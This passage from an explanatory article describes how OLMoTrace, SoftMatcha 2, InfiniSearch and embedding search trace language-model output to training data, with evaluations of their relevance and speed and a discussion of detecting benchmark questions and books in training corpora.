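The 24 lookups in the example give 24 spans, many of which are parts of others. The matches starting at "old" and "lighthouse" both end at "Point", the sixth token, so the second is part of the first. A match without its first token is still a match, so a span that starts later never ends earlier. OLMoTrace can therefore remove the redundant spans in one pass from left to right, keeping a span only if it ends later than every span before it. It keeps the span from "old", drops the one from "lighthouse", and keeps the one from "at", which ends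 at token 10. The spans from the next six starting positions also end at token 10, so it drops them. Seven spans remain in the whole response.

### Step 2: keep the rarest spans

OLMoTrace keeps K spans, where K is 5% of the response's length in tokens, rounded up. It keeps 2 of the seven spans in the 24-token example, and would keep 23 in a 458-token response. Highlighting all seven would clutter the short answer, and matches such as "The" or a single full stop are not worth a reader's attention.

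To choose them, it calculates each span's unigram probability. A token's unigram probability is its share of all tokens in the training data. For a span s made up of tokens t₁ to t_m, OLMoTrace multiplies these shares together:

$$P(s)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p(t_j).$$

OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest products. Each share is below 1, so every extra token lowers the product, and a rare token lowers it much more than a common one. This favours long, unusual spans. The team considered using the frequencies of two- or three-token sequences, but those are harder to compute and store in advance than one number for each token in the vocabulary.

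With invented token frequencies, rounded to powers of ten, the seven spans look like this:

| Span | Position | Length | Unigram probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 10⁻² |
| old lighthouse at Skerry Point | 2–6 | 5 | 10⁻²⁵ |
| at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats | 4–10 | 7 | 10⁻³³ |
| home | 11 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| . | 12 | 1 | 10⁻¹ |
| It is one of the most popular | 13–19 | 7 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
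| sights on the coast. | 20–24 | 5 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two spans that contain "Skerry Point" have the lowest probabilities, so OLMoTrace keeps them. If it ranked spans by length, "It is one of the most popular" would replace "old lighthouse at Skerry Point", and the user would see recipes that contain that phrase.

The 5% rule is a quota and sets no minimum for how distinctive a match must be. Text without a highlight may therefore still occur in the corpus. For example, OLMoTrace leaves "sights on the coast." unmarked, although the hotel brochure contains it word for word. Stock phrases also fill the quota when a response has no better matches. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3-Think for a conference biography of himself. The biography wrongly identified him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic.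 OLMoTrace's matches included "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" and "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", the latter from a text about another man. None of the documents were related to Willison. If the corpus doesn't contain the model's false claims in the same words, OLMoTrace can only show matches for the phrases around them.

### Steps 3 and 4: fetch documents and merge

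OLMoTrace fetches up to ten excerpts for each remaining span. If a span occurs more than ten times, it picks ten occurrences at random, which saves time and keeps the panel readable. According to Liu and colleagues, most maximal spans occur ten times or fewer. That makes sense, because a span that cannot be extended is usually long, and long phrases are rare. An early version discarded every span with more than ten occurrences. The team dropped that rule because many documents appear more than ten times in pretraining data, so discarding their spans would have made the results incomplete.

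Because of this limit, when a panel shows ten documents for a span, the training data may contain more. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), the launch announcement, gives an example in which OLMoTrace shows ten training documents that contain the same sentence as the response. The true number could be ten or ten thousand, and a direct infini-gram query would show which. Liu and colleagues write that OLMoTrace "faithfully retrieves all matches", unlike commercial search engines, which may drop results. This is true of the search for spans but not of the list of documents that users see.

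In the lighthouse example, OLMoTrace fetches the diary and the property listing for "old lighthouse at Skerry Point" and the newspaper for the other span. The spans share the words "at Skerry Point", and overlapping highlights would be hard to read, so OLMoTrace merges them into one that runs from "old" to "boats". It also merges excerpts from the same document into a single entry.

Merging can mislead readers because a highlighted span may not occur in one piece in any document, as Liu warns in the announcement. In the example, no document contains "old lighthouse at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats". The newspaper has one part, and the diary and listing have another. Before claiming that a model copied a long passage, a reader should click on the highlight and check what each document contains.

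### Step 5: rank the documents and colour them

A verbatim match can come from a document about a different subject. Liu gives the example of a response that says Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy". The same phrase appears in training documents about other people, and a user who saw one of those first might draw the wrong conclusion. OLMoTrace therefore lists the most relevant documents first.

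OLMoTrace ranks the documents it has fetched with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives more weight to rare words. The query is the user's question and the model's response together. OLMoTrace compares this query with about 500 tokens of text around each match, and it judges how rare a word is only among the fetched documents. All three documents in the example contain "Skerry Point", so those words have little effect on their order. The newspaper comes first because only it contains "still", "guides", "fishing" and "boats". The diary comes second because it shares the word "home" with the response, and the listing comes last.

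OLMoTrace sorts the scores into high, medium and low relevance and marks each document with a coloured bar, brightest for high relevance. A highlight gets the level of its most relevant document, so in the example the newspaper alone determines the colour of the merged highlight.

BM25 only counts shared words. Ai2 also tried neural embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Human judges found the two methods about equally good at picking relevant documents. Ai2 chose BM25 because it runs on ordinary processors, while the embedding models would have needed graphics processors.

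### How long a trace takes

OLMoTrace runs on a rented machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, and its index sits on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks. Disk reads limit its speed, as they do for infini-gram. The 40 steps of a lookup take two reads each, and every lookup has to run on all 12 shards:

$$40\times 2\times 12=960\ \text{reads per token of the response}.$$

The disks allow 80,000 reads a second, so each token takes 12 milliseconds and a response of 100 tokens takes 1.2 seconds.

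Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations that people at Ai2 had held with OLMo models in the Playground. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and tracing took 4.46 seconds on average. The formula predicts 5.5 seconds for that length, even though it leaves out the time to fetch documents. Memory probably explains at least part of the difference. Every lookup in a shard starts at the same middle entry of the array and then reads one of two others, so hundreds of lookups repeat the same early reads. The machine needs to fetch that data from disk only once and can then read it from memory.

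Ai2 turned off infini-gram's early reads for OLMoTrace because hundreds of simultaneous lookups already use the disks' full read capacity. Ai2 also runs two identical machines that share the same disks, so the service can handle more requests and stay up if one machine fails.

Tracing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it is longer for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When Willison asked Olmo 3-Think to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it produced 8,437 tokens, most of them reasoning. At 12 milliseconds per token, tracing them all would take more than a minute and a half.

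### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues used the same 98 conversations to test whether the documents at the top of the panel are relevant. A human expert scored the first five documents for each response from 0 to 3. The guidelines explain the scale with a question about the symptoms of breast cancer:

| Score | Meaning | Example of a document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Different topic | Symptoms of a heart attack |
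| 1 | Broader topic, or too little information | Cancer in general |
| 2 | Right topic, but a different context or too specific | A side effect of breast cancer treatment |
| 3 | Direct match in topic and scope | A symptom of breast cancer |

With an early version of OLMoTrace, the first document scored 1.90 on average, and the top five averaged 1.43. The team then gave the same task to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. GPT-4o's scores were somewhat lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but its ranking of the documents mostly matched the expert's (the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order). The team then changed one setting at a time and used GPT-4o to score the results. The percentages below count a document as relevant if it scored 2 or 3, and each row adds one change to the row above it.

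| Version of OLMoTrace | Average score, top five | First document relevant | Top five relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1.28 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| Keeps spans that occur more than ten times | 1.37 | 57.1% | 49.4% |
| Ranks spans by rarity instead of length | 1.44 | 64.3% | 52.9% |
| BM25 reads 500 tokens around the match instead of 100 | 1.49 | 62.2% | 54.5% |
| BM25 also uses the user's question (final version) | 1.50 | 63.3% | 55.1% |

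Ranking by rarity raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 49.4% to 52.9%. The first document was relevant in 64.3% of conversations, up from 57.1%. This is the largest gain in the table for the first document, but it amounts to seven more conversations out of 98.

The first document's average score in the final version was 1.82. It was relevant about as often in the early version (62.2%) as in the final one (63.3%), a difference of one conversation. Most of the improvement came lower in the list. Even in the final version, GPT-4o judged that nearly half of the top five documents were on a different or broader topic, or gave too little information.

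These figures may slightly overstate how well the final version performs, since the team chose its settings using the same judge that scored it, apparently on the same conversations. No human scored the final version. The scale also measures only whether a document is about the right subject. A page could score 3 and still contradict the response, so a bright highlight does not mean the page supports the response.

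### What the published examples show

Liu and colleagues present three uses: checking a fact, tracing a "creative" phrase and tracing a piece of arithmetic.

For the factual claim about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found ten documents with the same words. For most pretraining documents, the user can open the full entry and get the address of the original web page. The tool leads the user to a source within seconds, but the user still has to read the passage in context and decide whether the website is reliable.

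In the example of a "creative" phrase, OLMo wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that OLMo did not coin the phrase, but it is weaker evidence of where the model learned it. Bilbo Baggins shouts the line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction is probably one of many pages that repeat it.

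The arithmetic is the matched line about choosing 4 things from 10, which OLMo wrote while solving a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest. Liu and colleagues give it as:

$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210.$$

In the launch announcement, Liu remarks that the expression appears several times in the training data, so the model could easily have memorised it. But a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line, because this is the standard way to set out the calculation. The match therefore doesn't show whether OLMo memorised the step.

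The announcement also describes how a match helped Ai2 correct its training data. OLMo 2 13B Instruct gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples. Ai2 then removed text mentioning such dates from the post-training data for the 32-billion-parameter model. This is probably the most useful of the examples, because the claim was specific and odd, the matching documents came from a small dataset Ai2 controlled, and Ai2 could act without proving that those examples had caused the error.

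### Which models it covers

OLMoTrace launched in April 2025 with support for three models: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. The models share their pretraining and mid-training data and differ slightly in their post-training data. OLMoTrace's core code is open source.

Ai2 extended OLMoTrace to its next generation of models in November 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Ai2 wrote that "Olmo 3 integrates with OlmoTrace" (its current spelling of the name). It suggested asking Olmo 3-Think, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a general-knowledge question and then tracing the answer. In its December newsletter, Ai2 (2025) listed OlmoTrace among the Playground's features. Ai2 also added two improved models, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, to the Playground that month, according to an update to the *Olmo 3* announcement.

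The Playground was still active in August 2026, when Ai2 (2026) added olmOCR 2, a model that turns documents into structured text. On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small language models for research on training, in an announcement that links to the Playground but does not mention OlmoTrace. Olmo 3 is therefore the most recent family for which Ai2 has clearly confirmed OlmoTrace support, and it is uncertain whether the tool also covers Olmo 3.1 or Olmicro.

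## How can a search find training text that says the same thing in other words?

An exact search for "olympics gold medalist" finds 838 matches in FineWeb-Edu, an open web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, but misses all 95,816 occurrences of "Olympic gold medalist". An added comma or a British spelling can also prevent a match. Paraphrases are even harder to find. The history of Seattle that describes a tower for the "Century 21 Exposition" shares almost no phrase with OLMo's sentence about the Space Needle, and a French page about the tower would share little more than names.

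In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much string matching can miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, which are items that state the same task or give away the solution. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The test's solution uses a loop, while a training document solves the same task with a function that calls itself, and the two programs have hardly a line in common.

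They then ran the duplicates through the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data, most of which look for shared strings. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters caught 10.9% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and 0.6% of those from MBPP. Ai2 had already filtered this data for test questions, which probably removed some of the duplicates that were easier to catch, so string matching may do somewhat better on unfiltered text.

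### Similar words in the same order

SoftMatcha 2, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, searches for phrases as infini-gram does but also finds passages with similar, extra or missing words. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as the words have less in common.

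To compare a query with a phrase of the same length, the engine combines the similarities c₁ to c_m of the words in each position:

$$\mathrm{sim}=1-\log_{\beta}\Bigl(1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\bigr)\Bigr),\qquad \beta=10^4.$$

The resulting score is close to the lowest of the word similarities, with a small deduction for any other differences. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the similarities are 0.63 for the first word and 0.85 for the second, and the phrases score 0.62. Without this deduction, "gold medal" and "gold medals" would tie as matches for "silver medal", although the first is closer. Each extra or missing word multiplies the score by a factor below 1. The factor depends on how much information the word carries, so dropping "the" lowers the score only slightly.

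The difficulty is the number of phrases to check. If each word of a five-word query has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible phrases, and a suffix array can look up only one at a time. SoftMatcha 2 avoids most of these lookups by building the phrases word by word. For the query "olympics gold medal", it proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
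2. It extends each of them with words similar to "gold" and drops every two-word phrase that the corpus doesn't contain.
3. It extends the remaining phrases with words similar to "medal" and again drops those that don't occur.

Dropping a phrase early doesn't miss any matches, because a longer phrase can't occur if its beginning doesn't. It greatly reduces the work, because most combinations of words never appear in real text. In a test on 8.6 billion tokens, the first five words of a query typically had about 10,700 sufficiently similar word sequences, but only about 29 of them occurred in the corpus.

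Each remaining lookup also has to be fast, so SoftMatcha 2 stores the text of every 12-token stretch of the corpus, rather than pointers to it, in alphabetical order. It keeps a smaller copy in memory, with one in every 128 to 256 entries.

*SoftMatcha 2* illustrates the lookup with the text "pattern match for a trillion scale corpus" and stretches of two words. The sorted list is "a trillion", "corpus", "for a", "match for", "pattern match", "scale corpus", "trillion scale". If the copy in memory holds every third entry, it contains "a trillion", "match for" and "trillion scale". A search for "pattern match" first uses this copy to work out that the phrase belongs between "match for" and "trillion scale". It then finds the phrase by reading that part of the full list from disk in one go.

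The trade-off is a limit of 12 tokens per query and a bigger index. Without compression, the sorted list for FineWeb-Edu would take 40 terabytes. Compression reduces it to 5.6 terabytes because many stretches repeat. The whole index, including the text, takes 21.6 terabytes, while infini-gram's index of the same corpus takes 9.9 terabytes without the raw text.

The developers timed the engine on 400 queries of up to ten tokens, written by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. In searches of all 1.4 trillion tokens, half the queries finished within 90 milliseconds and 95% within 278 milliseconds.

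### What a soft match can get wrong

Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors can be close. For the query "olympics gold medalist", the phrase "olympics silver medalist" scores 84.8%, while "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query, scores only 82.0%. In a German corpus, a query meaning "I love books but" returned a phrase meaning "I hate books". In a French corpus, "I eat meat" returned "does not eat meat". A soft match therefore shows that the corpus contains a phrase with similar words in a similar order, but that phrase may contradict the query rather than support it.

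The engine also compares words one at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It uses separate word vectors for each language and can't find translations.

These limits help explain the results of its search for leaked test questions. The team took 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks and cut each into overlapping pieces of ten tokens. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its pieces had a match in FineWeb-Edu with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching flagged 36 more. The team read all 36 and confirmed 29.

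Eighteen of the 29 were copies with small changes, often just an added comma. One question in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, is an unfinished sentence about how charges flow in direct current. The corpus contains almost the same sentence, completed with the answer, "in one direction". The other 11 had the same wording with different numbers. One problem in the MATH benchmark is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A page in the corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, along with a worked solution. Exact matching had missed these questions, but they make up only 1.1% of the sample. This figure doesn't measure how rare paraphrased test questions are. Spiesberger and colleagues, who accepted any training item that taught the same task, found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem.

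A second experiment used real paraphrases. The team took 400 sentences from a collection of 10,000 documents, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrite them, and checked whether each method ranked the original document first.

| Method | Original document ranked first |
|---|---|
| Infini-gram, on four-word pieces | 65.5% |
| BM25, on single words | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2, on four-word pieces | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2, with more weight for rare phrases | 85.8% |

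BM25 ignores word order and treats synonyms as unrelated words, yet it came within three points of the best result. In a collection of 10,000 documents, the few rare words left after a rewrite are usually enough to identify the source. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, far more documents share those words, so all four figures would probably be lower.

### Asking a language model for keywords

A person who finds nothing with one search term tries another. Ruckdeschel and colleagues automated this in InfiniSearch, which uses a language model to generate other terms to look up in infini-gram's unchanged index.

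Suppose the query is "What is vicarious trauma and how to cope with it?" Vicarious trauma is the distress that people such as therapists can develop from working with trauma victims. The language model picks out the key terms and generates about five alternatives for each, such as "secondary traumatic stress" and "compassion fatigue". It also adds about ten associated terms, such as "burnout prevention".

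InfiniSearch turns these into the AND/OR queries that infini-gram supports. It looks for "Vicarious" or "vicarious" within ten tokens of "Trauma" or "trauma", to allow for capital letters and small changes in wording. It then counts how often each term occurs, because a term can be too common to be useful. In the team's test collection, "vicarious trauma" had 600 matches and "career" had millions. InfiniSearch searches for rare terms directly and combines common ones in pairs until they are specific enough. It stops at about 40,000 matches, which yield about 25,000 different documents. A small embedding model cuts these to the 1,000 most similar to the query. Another small model then processes the query together with each of the top 100 documents to rank them.

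Ruckdeschel and colleagues tested the keywords on 301 questions about MS MARCO, a standard collection of web pages. The key terms from the questions alone occurred in 69.6% of the relevant documents, a share known as recall. Adding the alternatives suggested by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, raised recall to 82.3%, and adding the associated terms raised it to 85.0%. Recall averaged 45.4% for the worst tenth of the questions.

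These figures are a ceiling, since reaching 85% meant fetching 3.8 million documents per question to find an average of 228 relevant ones. Recall was 39% after InfiniSearch had applied its limit and picked 1,000 documents. BM25 reached 35%, or 38% with the same added keywords. InfiniSearch had a larger lead in the top 100 documents, with 22% recall against 14% for BM25. The best system built for this collection, which combined several kinds of search with a much larger ranking model, reached 81% in its top 1,000.

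InfiniSearch is also slow. Its first stage took a median of 32.7 seconds per question, excluding the time the language model needs to suggest keywords, while BM25 took 0.39 seconds. Most of the delay comes from about 227 separate calls to the index, many of them only to count terms. The embedding model took another 20.8 seconds.

BM25 is the more practical choice for a collection of this size. InfiniSearch, however, can use the existing public infini-gram index of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens. Ruckdeschel and colleagues had no BM25 index of those tokens for comparison. They think better query construction could reduce the number of calls.

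### The "vicarious trauma" case

To show what this adds at full scale, the team asked OLMo 2 32B the question about vicarious trauma and traced the answer with both tools. According to one sentence of the answer, vicarious trauma can cause "similar symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout" and a changed outlook on life.

OLMoTrace found parts of this list word for word, but in documents about other subjects. One was about nicotine and caffeine, which both "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety", headache and insomnia. Others listed mental disorders among doctors and problems associated with perfectionism. Ranking by relevance can't fix this, because OLMoTrace ranks only documents that already contain a verbatim match.

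For InfiniSearch, the team used Claude Opus 4.6 to split a paragraph of the answer into eleven claims and searched for each one. The top document for the claim about changes in outlook explained that vicarious trauma alters how helpers see "themselves, others and the world". The team then mixed OLMoTrace's documents into InfiniSearch's results and ranked them all by relevance to each claim. Out of about 180 documents per claim, the best one from OLMoTrace ranked 84th or 85th on average, and 46th at its highest.

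The comparison covers a single prompt and favoured InfiniSearch, because the model that ranks its results was also used to evaluate OLMoTrace's. Some of the top documents also provide only weak support. For the claim that burnout can be a symptom of vicarious trauma, the excerpt says only that certain positive experiences "can help mitigate the effects of burnout". A document about concussion appeared lower in the results because of the associated term "cognitive disruption".

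Still, the example is convincing evidence that matching words is a poor way to find support for a claim when those words are a stock list. It doesn't show whether a document influenced the model's output, because the ranking measures only how well a document fits the claim.

A system can also have a language model check directly whether a document supports an answer. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) uses this approach to determine whether a model's pretraining data contains the answer to a question. The system searches for documents that contain the question's keywords, and a language model judges whether any of them answers it. If none does, the system tries again with a vector search. It labels the question "unanswerable" unless it finds a document with the answer, so the label can also mean that the search missed one.

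### Searching by vector

Embedding search compares whole passages instead of words. Developers cut the corpus into chunks, then compute and store a vector for each one. The search computes a vector for the query in the same way and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the query, or a translation if the embedding model has learned both languages.

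ELIA, a web application for exploring how OLMo 2 7B works, offers this kind of search under the name "Influence Tracing". *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes an index of Dolma, an open corpus built for the OLMo models. ELIA searches with the user's prompt, not the model's response, so it would show the same documents whether the model completed "The capital of France is" with Paris or with Lyon. The documents may be useful background, but the method does far less than its name suggests.

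For Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, the search starts from the response. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) indexed the model's training corpus as 11 billion chunks of up to a few hundred tokens each. Each chunk has a vector of 1,024 numbers, which would normally take 4,096 bytes. They compressed each vector to 64 bytes, which brought the index down to 808 gigabytes. An infini-gram index of the same 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 10.5 terabytes at seven bytes per token, although that would include the text.

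To trace a response, the system runs each chunk of it through Steerling and averages the model's internal activity into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A different model produced the vectors in the index, so a small additional network converts this vector into one that can be compared with them. The system then looks up the training chunks with the nearest vectors.

Using the model's internal activity doesn't necessarily bring the search closer to measuring influence, because Madsen and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce the vector that the embedding model would give the same text. The better the network does this, the closer the result comes to an ordinary embedding search with the response as the query. They describe the method as a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

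They also report that when the query is a chunk from the index, the search returns that same chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression does little damage to the search, but the test doesn't measure how often the chunks found for a real response are relevant.

### Why closeness is weaker evidence than a match

Anyone can verify a verbatim match by reading the two strings, but how close two passages are in a vector search depends on the embedding model, and another model may place different passages close together. A vector search also always returns the nearest chunk, even when the corpus contains nothing relevant. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for problems like those in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, the closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4. They checked these by hand and found no duplicates.

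High scores are better evidence of duplication, but not proof. For the programming problems, 60% to 85% of the matches with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. The rest were close for other reasons, such as a shared topic. A single vector summarises a whole chunk, so two pages that differ only in a date can have nearly the same vector even though they contradict each other. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find candidates and had a language model judge each pair.

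A failed embedding search is also weaker evidence that the text is absent. Infini-gram counts every occurrence of a phrase, so a count of zero means the phrase isn't in the index. An embedding search returns a fixed number of results and may miss a match ranked just below the cutoff. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, but the team found duplicates for 75.9% when they checked the 100 closest matches in each of the training datasets. Searches of large indexes such as Steerling's can also overlook close vectors because, to save time, the vectors are divided into clusters and only the few clusters nearest to the query are searched.

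Computing time also limits how much text a search can cover. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. Embedding these 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight H100s, which are powerful Nvidia graphics processors. At that rate, embedding OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's 4.6 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, would take one H100 roughly three years.

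### A test with known sources

Nobody knows which documents are the right ones for an ordinary model's answers, so it is hard to say how often any of these methods finds them. To get around this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They then continued training nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and on rewritten versions of them. If a model could later answer a question about one of these inventions, it could hardly have learned the answer anywhere else.

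Each article came with five short-answer questions that the models did not see in training. For each response, a search method ranked the documents by how likely they were to be its source. The measure was Recall@10, the share of responses for which a valid source appeared among the first ten results. Paraphrases of the article counted as valid. The collection also contained "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answers. A method that detects only the topic will rank them as highly as the real source.

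The team compared eleven existing methods. Nine used embeddings, and two used MinHash, which estimates the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common. The team also built two methods. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison of the model's internal activity when it reads a document and when it reads its answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained on known pairs of responses and sources, with the anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. The team tested it on articles whose pairs it had not seen. The table gives the average Recall@10 over the nine models.

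| How the question was put | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly, in several steps | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The rise from 37.3 to 52.2 is substantial, especially since the first column reports the best of the eleven methods for each model and type of question. Nobody could pick that method in practice without knowing the sources, and the choice greatly affects the results. For plain questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, one embedding method found the source for 4.3% of responses when it searched with the answer alone and for 33.3% when it also used the question. When the questions contained unrelated words, searching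 with the answer alone did better, finding the source for 37.3% of responses, compared with 13.4% when the method also used the question.

The comparison provides little evidence about searching for words, because its eleven methods included neither BM25 nor exact phrase search. MinHash did no better than chance on the two models for which the paper gives full results, but it was a poor fit for the task because it measures overlap as a share of the two texts combined. A three-word answer therefore scores near zero against a full article that contains it word for word.

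Even under good conditions, with only a few thousand articles to search, the existing methods failed to put a valid source in the top ten for nearly half of the plain questions. A real training corpus has billions of documents, many of which state the same fact. ScoringModel would be hard to use on such a corpus because it has to be trained on responses whose sources are known. The experiment also measures whether a document supports a response more directly than whether it influenced the response. The models were trained on several versions of each article, and any valid version counts as correct, even if the model learned the fact from another one. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

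### Choosing a method

Methods that tolerate more rewording generally can't guarantee finding every match. For a distinctive phrase, an exact search is the natural first step, and SoftMatcha 2 can then search for variants. For a factual claim, a keyword or embedding search is more likely to find a supporting document, but someone still has to read the results.

| Method | Finds every match? | Respects word order? | Tolerates paraphrase? | Cost |
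|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Yes | Yes | No | 7 bytes per token; milliseconds per search |
| SoftMatcha 2 | Yes, above a chosen similarity, but shows 20 phrases by default | Yes | Similar single words, and extra or missing words | 21.6 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens; usually under 0.3 seconds |
| BM25 | No, ranks documents | No | Only if enough words stay the same | 0.39 seconds on 33 billion tokens |
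| InfiniSearch | No, stops at a limit | Only within phrases | Terms that the language model suggests | 33 seconds on 33 billion tokens, plus ranking |
| Embedding search | No, returns the nearest chunks | Only loosely | Yes, but also returns text on the same topic | Graphics processors to embed the corpus; 808 gigabytes for 1.5 trillion tokens |
| ScoringModel | No, ranks documents | Only loosely | Yes, within the limits of its training | Needs responses with known sources; tested on thousands of articles |

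## Can a search settle whether a text was in the training data?

A novelist who suspects that a language model was trained on her book can search the model's training corpus for a sentence from the book. If the developer has published the whole corpus and the index covers it, a match proves that the sentence is there. A count of zero shows only that the indexed text doesn't contain that exact sequence of tokens, so the sentence may still be there in a slightly different form.

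A match proves only that the corpus contains the matching words. A sentence from a novel may match because a review quotes it, and a short phrase may match by coincidence. When Xu and colleagues searched web text for test questions, they found "Where do you buy vegetables?" in dialogue unrelated to the test. Matches for several long sentences from different chapters would be much better evidence that the corpus contains the novel itself.

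### How a text can be present and return zero

In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus contains many copies of all six. In one sample, infini-gram found 585 of the sentences but not the other 49. About one time in 13, then, a search for a single sentence would have wrongly suggested that the book was absent.

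Copies of a book differ in small ways. A curly quotation mark instead of a straight one, or a line break in a different place, changes the tokens, and the match fails. Longer queries are more likely to include such a difference, so a search for a whole paragraph is the most likely to fail. Nik Khah extended twelve passages word by word, from 6 words to 40. Most kept the same number of matches throughout, but a few lost about nine-tenths of their matches somewhere after 25 words, and one had none left by the tenth word. A 140-word paragraph typically returned no matches.

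Tokenisation causes further misses. A word that follows a space and the same word attached to a quotation mark can be different tokens, so a search for "Great" misses the places where "Great" opens a quotation, as Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out. Differences in capitalisation also cause misses. In a test of 400 queries reported in *SoftMatcha 2*, infini-gram found nothing for 12.3% of them in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The SoftMatcha 2 engine's exact search, which is less strict about capitals and the beginnings of words, found nothing for 5.8%, so more than half of infini-gram's zeros were due to its stricter matching. Researchers can avoid some of these misses by searching for variants together. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count medical diagnoses, joined each phrase with OR to a version that begins with a space. Infini-gram accepts at most four variants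 joined this way.

The index may also leave out part of the training data. Infini-gram's manual lists one index for OLMo 2's pretraining data and others for the full training data of particular chat models. A search of the pretraining index will miss any text that occurs only in a later training stage. Nik Khah's counts have this gap because they come from the pretraining index.

A failed query can also be mistaken for a count of zero. When the public service can't process a request, it returns an error message instead of a count, and a program that doesn't check for errors may record this as no matches. Nik Khah began every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if even that returned zero.

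None of these precautions helps if the corpus contains only a paraphrase of the text, like the reworded test problems that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. Some developers also train on synthetic text that a language model has rewritten from web pages. If they keep only the rewritten version, a search for the original wording correctly returns zero matches, even though the model trained on the page's content.

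A result of zero matches is more convincing if the user has searched the full index for several short, distinctive sentences from the text, tried variants of each, and checked that the service was working. If every search returns nothing, the corpus probably doesn't contain the text in its original wording.

### Test questions in web crawls

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini, the compressed version of the engine, to search the Pile, DCLM-baseline and monthly Common Crawl releases from 2025 for test questions from 24 benchmarks. They took at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. For reading tests, they searched for the passage the questions are about.

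They cut each question into pieces of 50 characters, or about nine words, with a new piece starting at every word. If S is the set of pieces, the score is the share that occur anywhere in the corpus:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{count}(s)>0].$$

A question is "clean" if less than 20% of its pieces occur in the corpus, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. A question with 17 of its 20 pieces in the corpus scores 85% and counts as dirty. The pieces can come from different documents, so a high score does not strictly prove that the corpus has the whole question. But a question can still count as dirty if one part of it differs slightly from the corpus, even though a search for the full text would miss it.

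Twelve of the 24 benchmarks had a notable share of dirty questions. The table shows some of the worst cases and two programming tests that were almost entirely clean.

| Benchmark | Highest share of dirty questions | Where | Lowest share in a crawl, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
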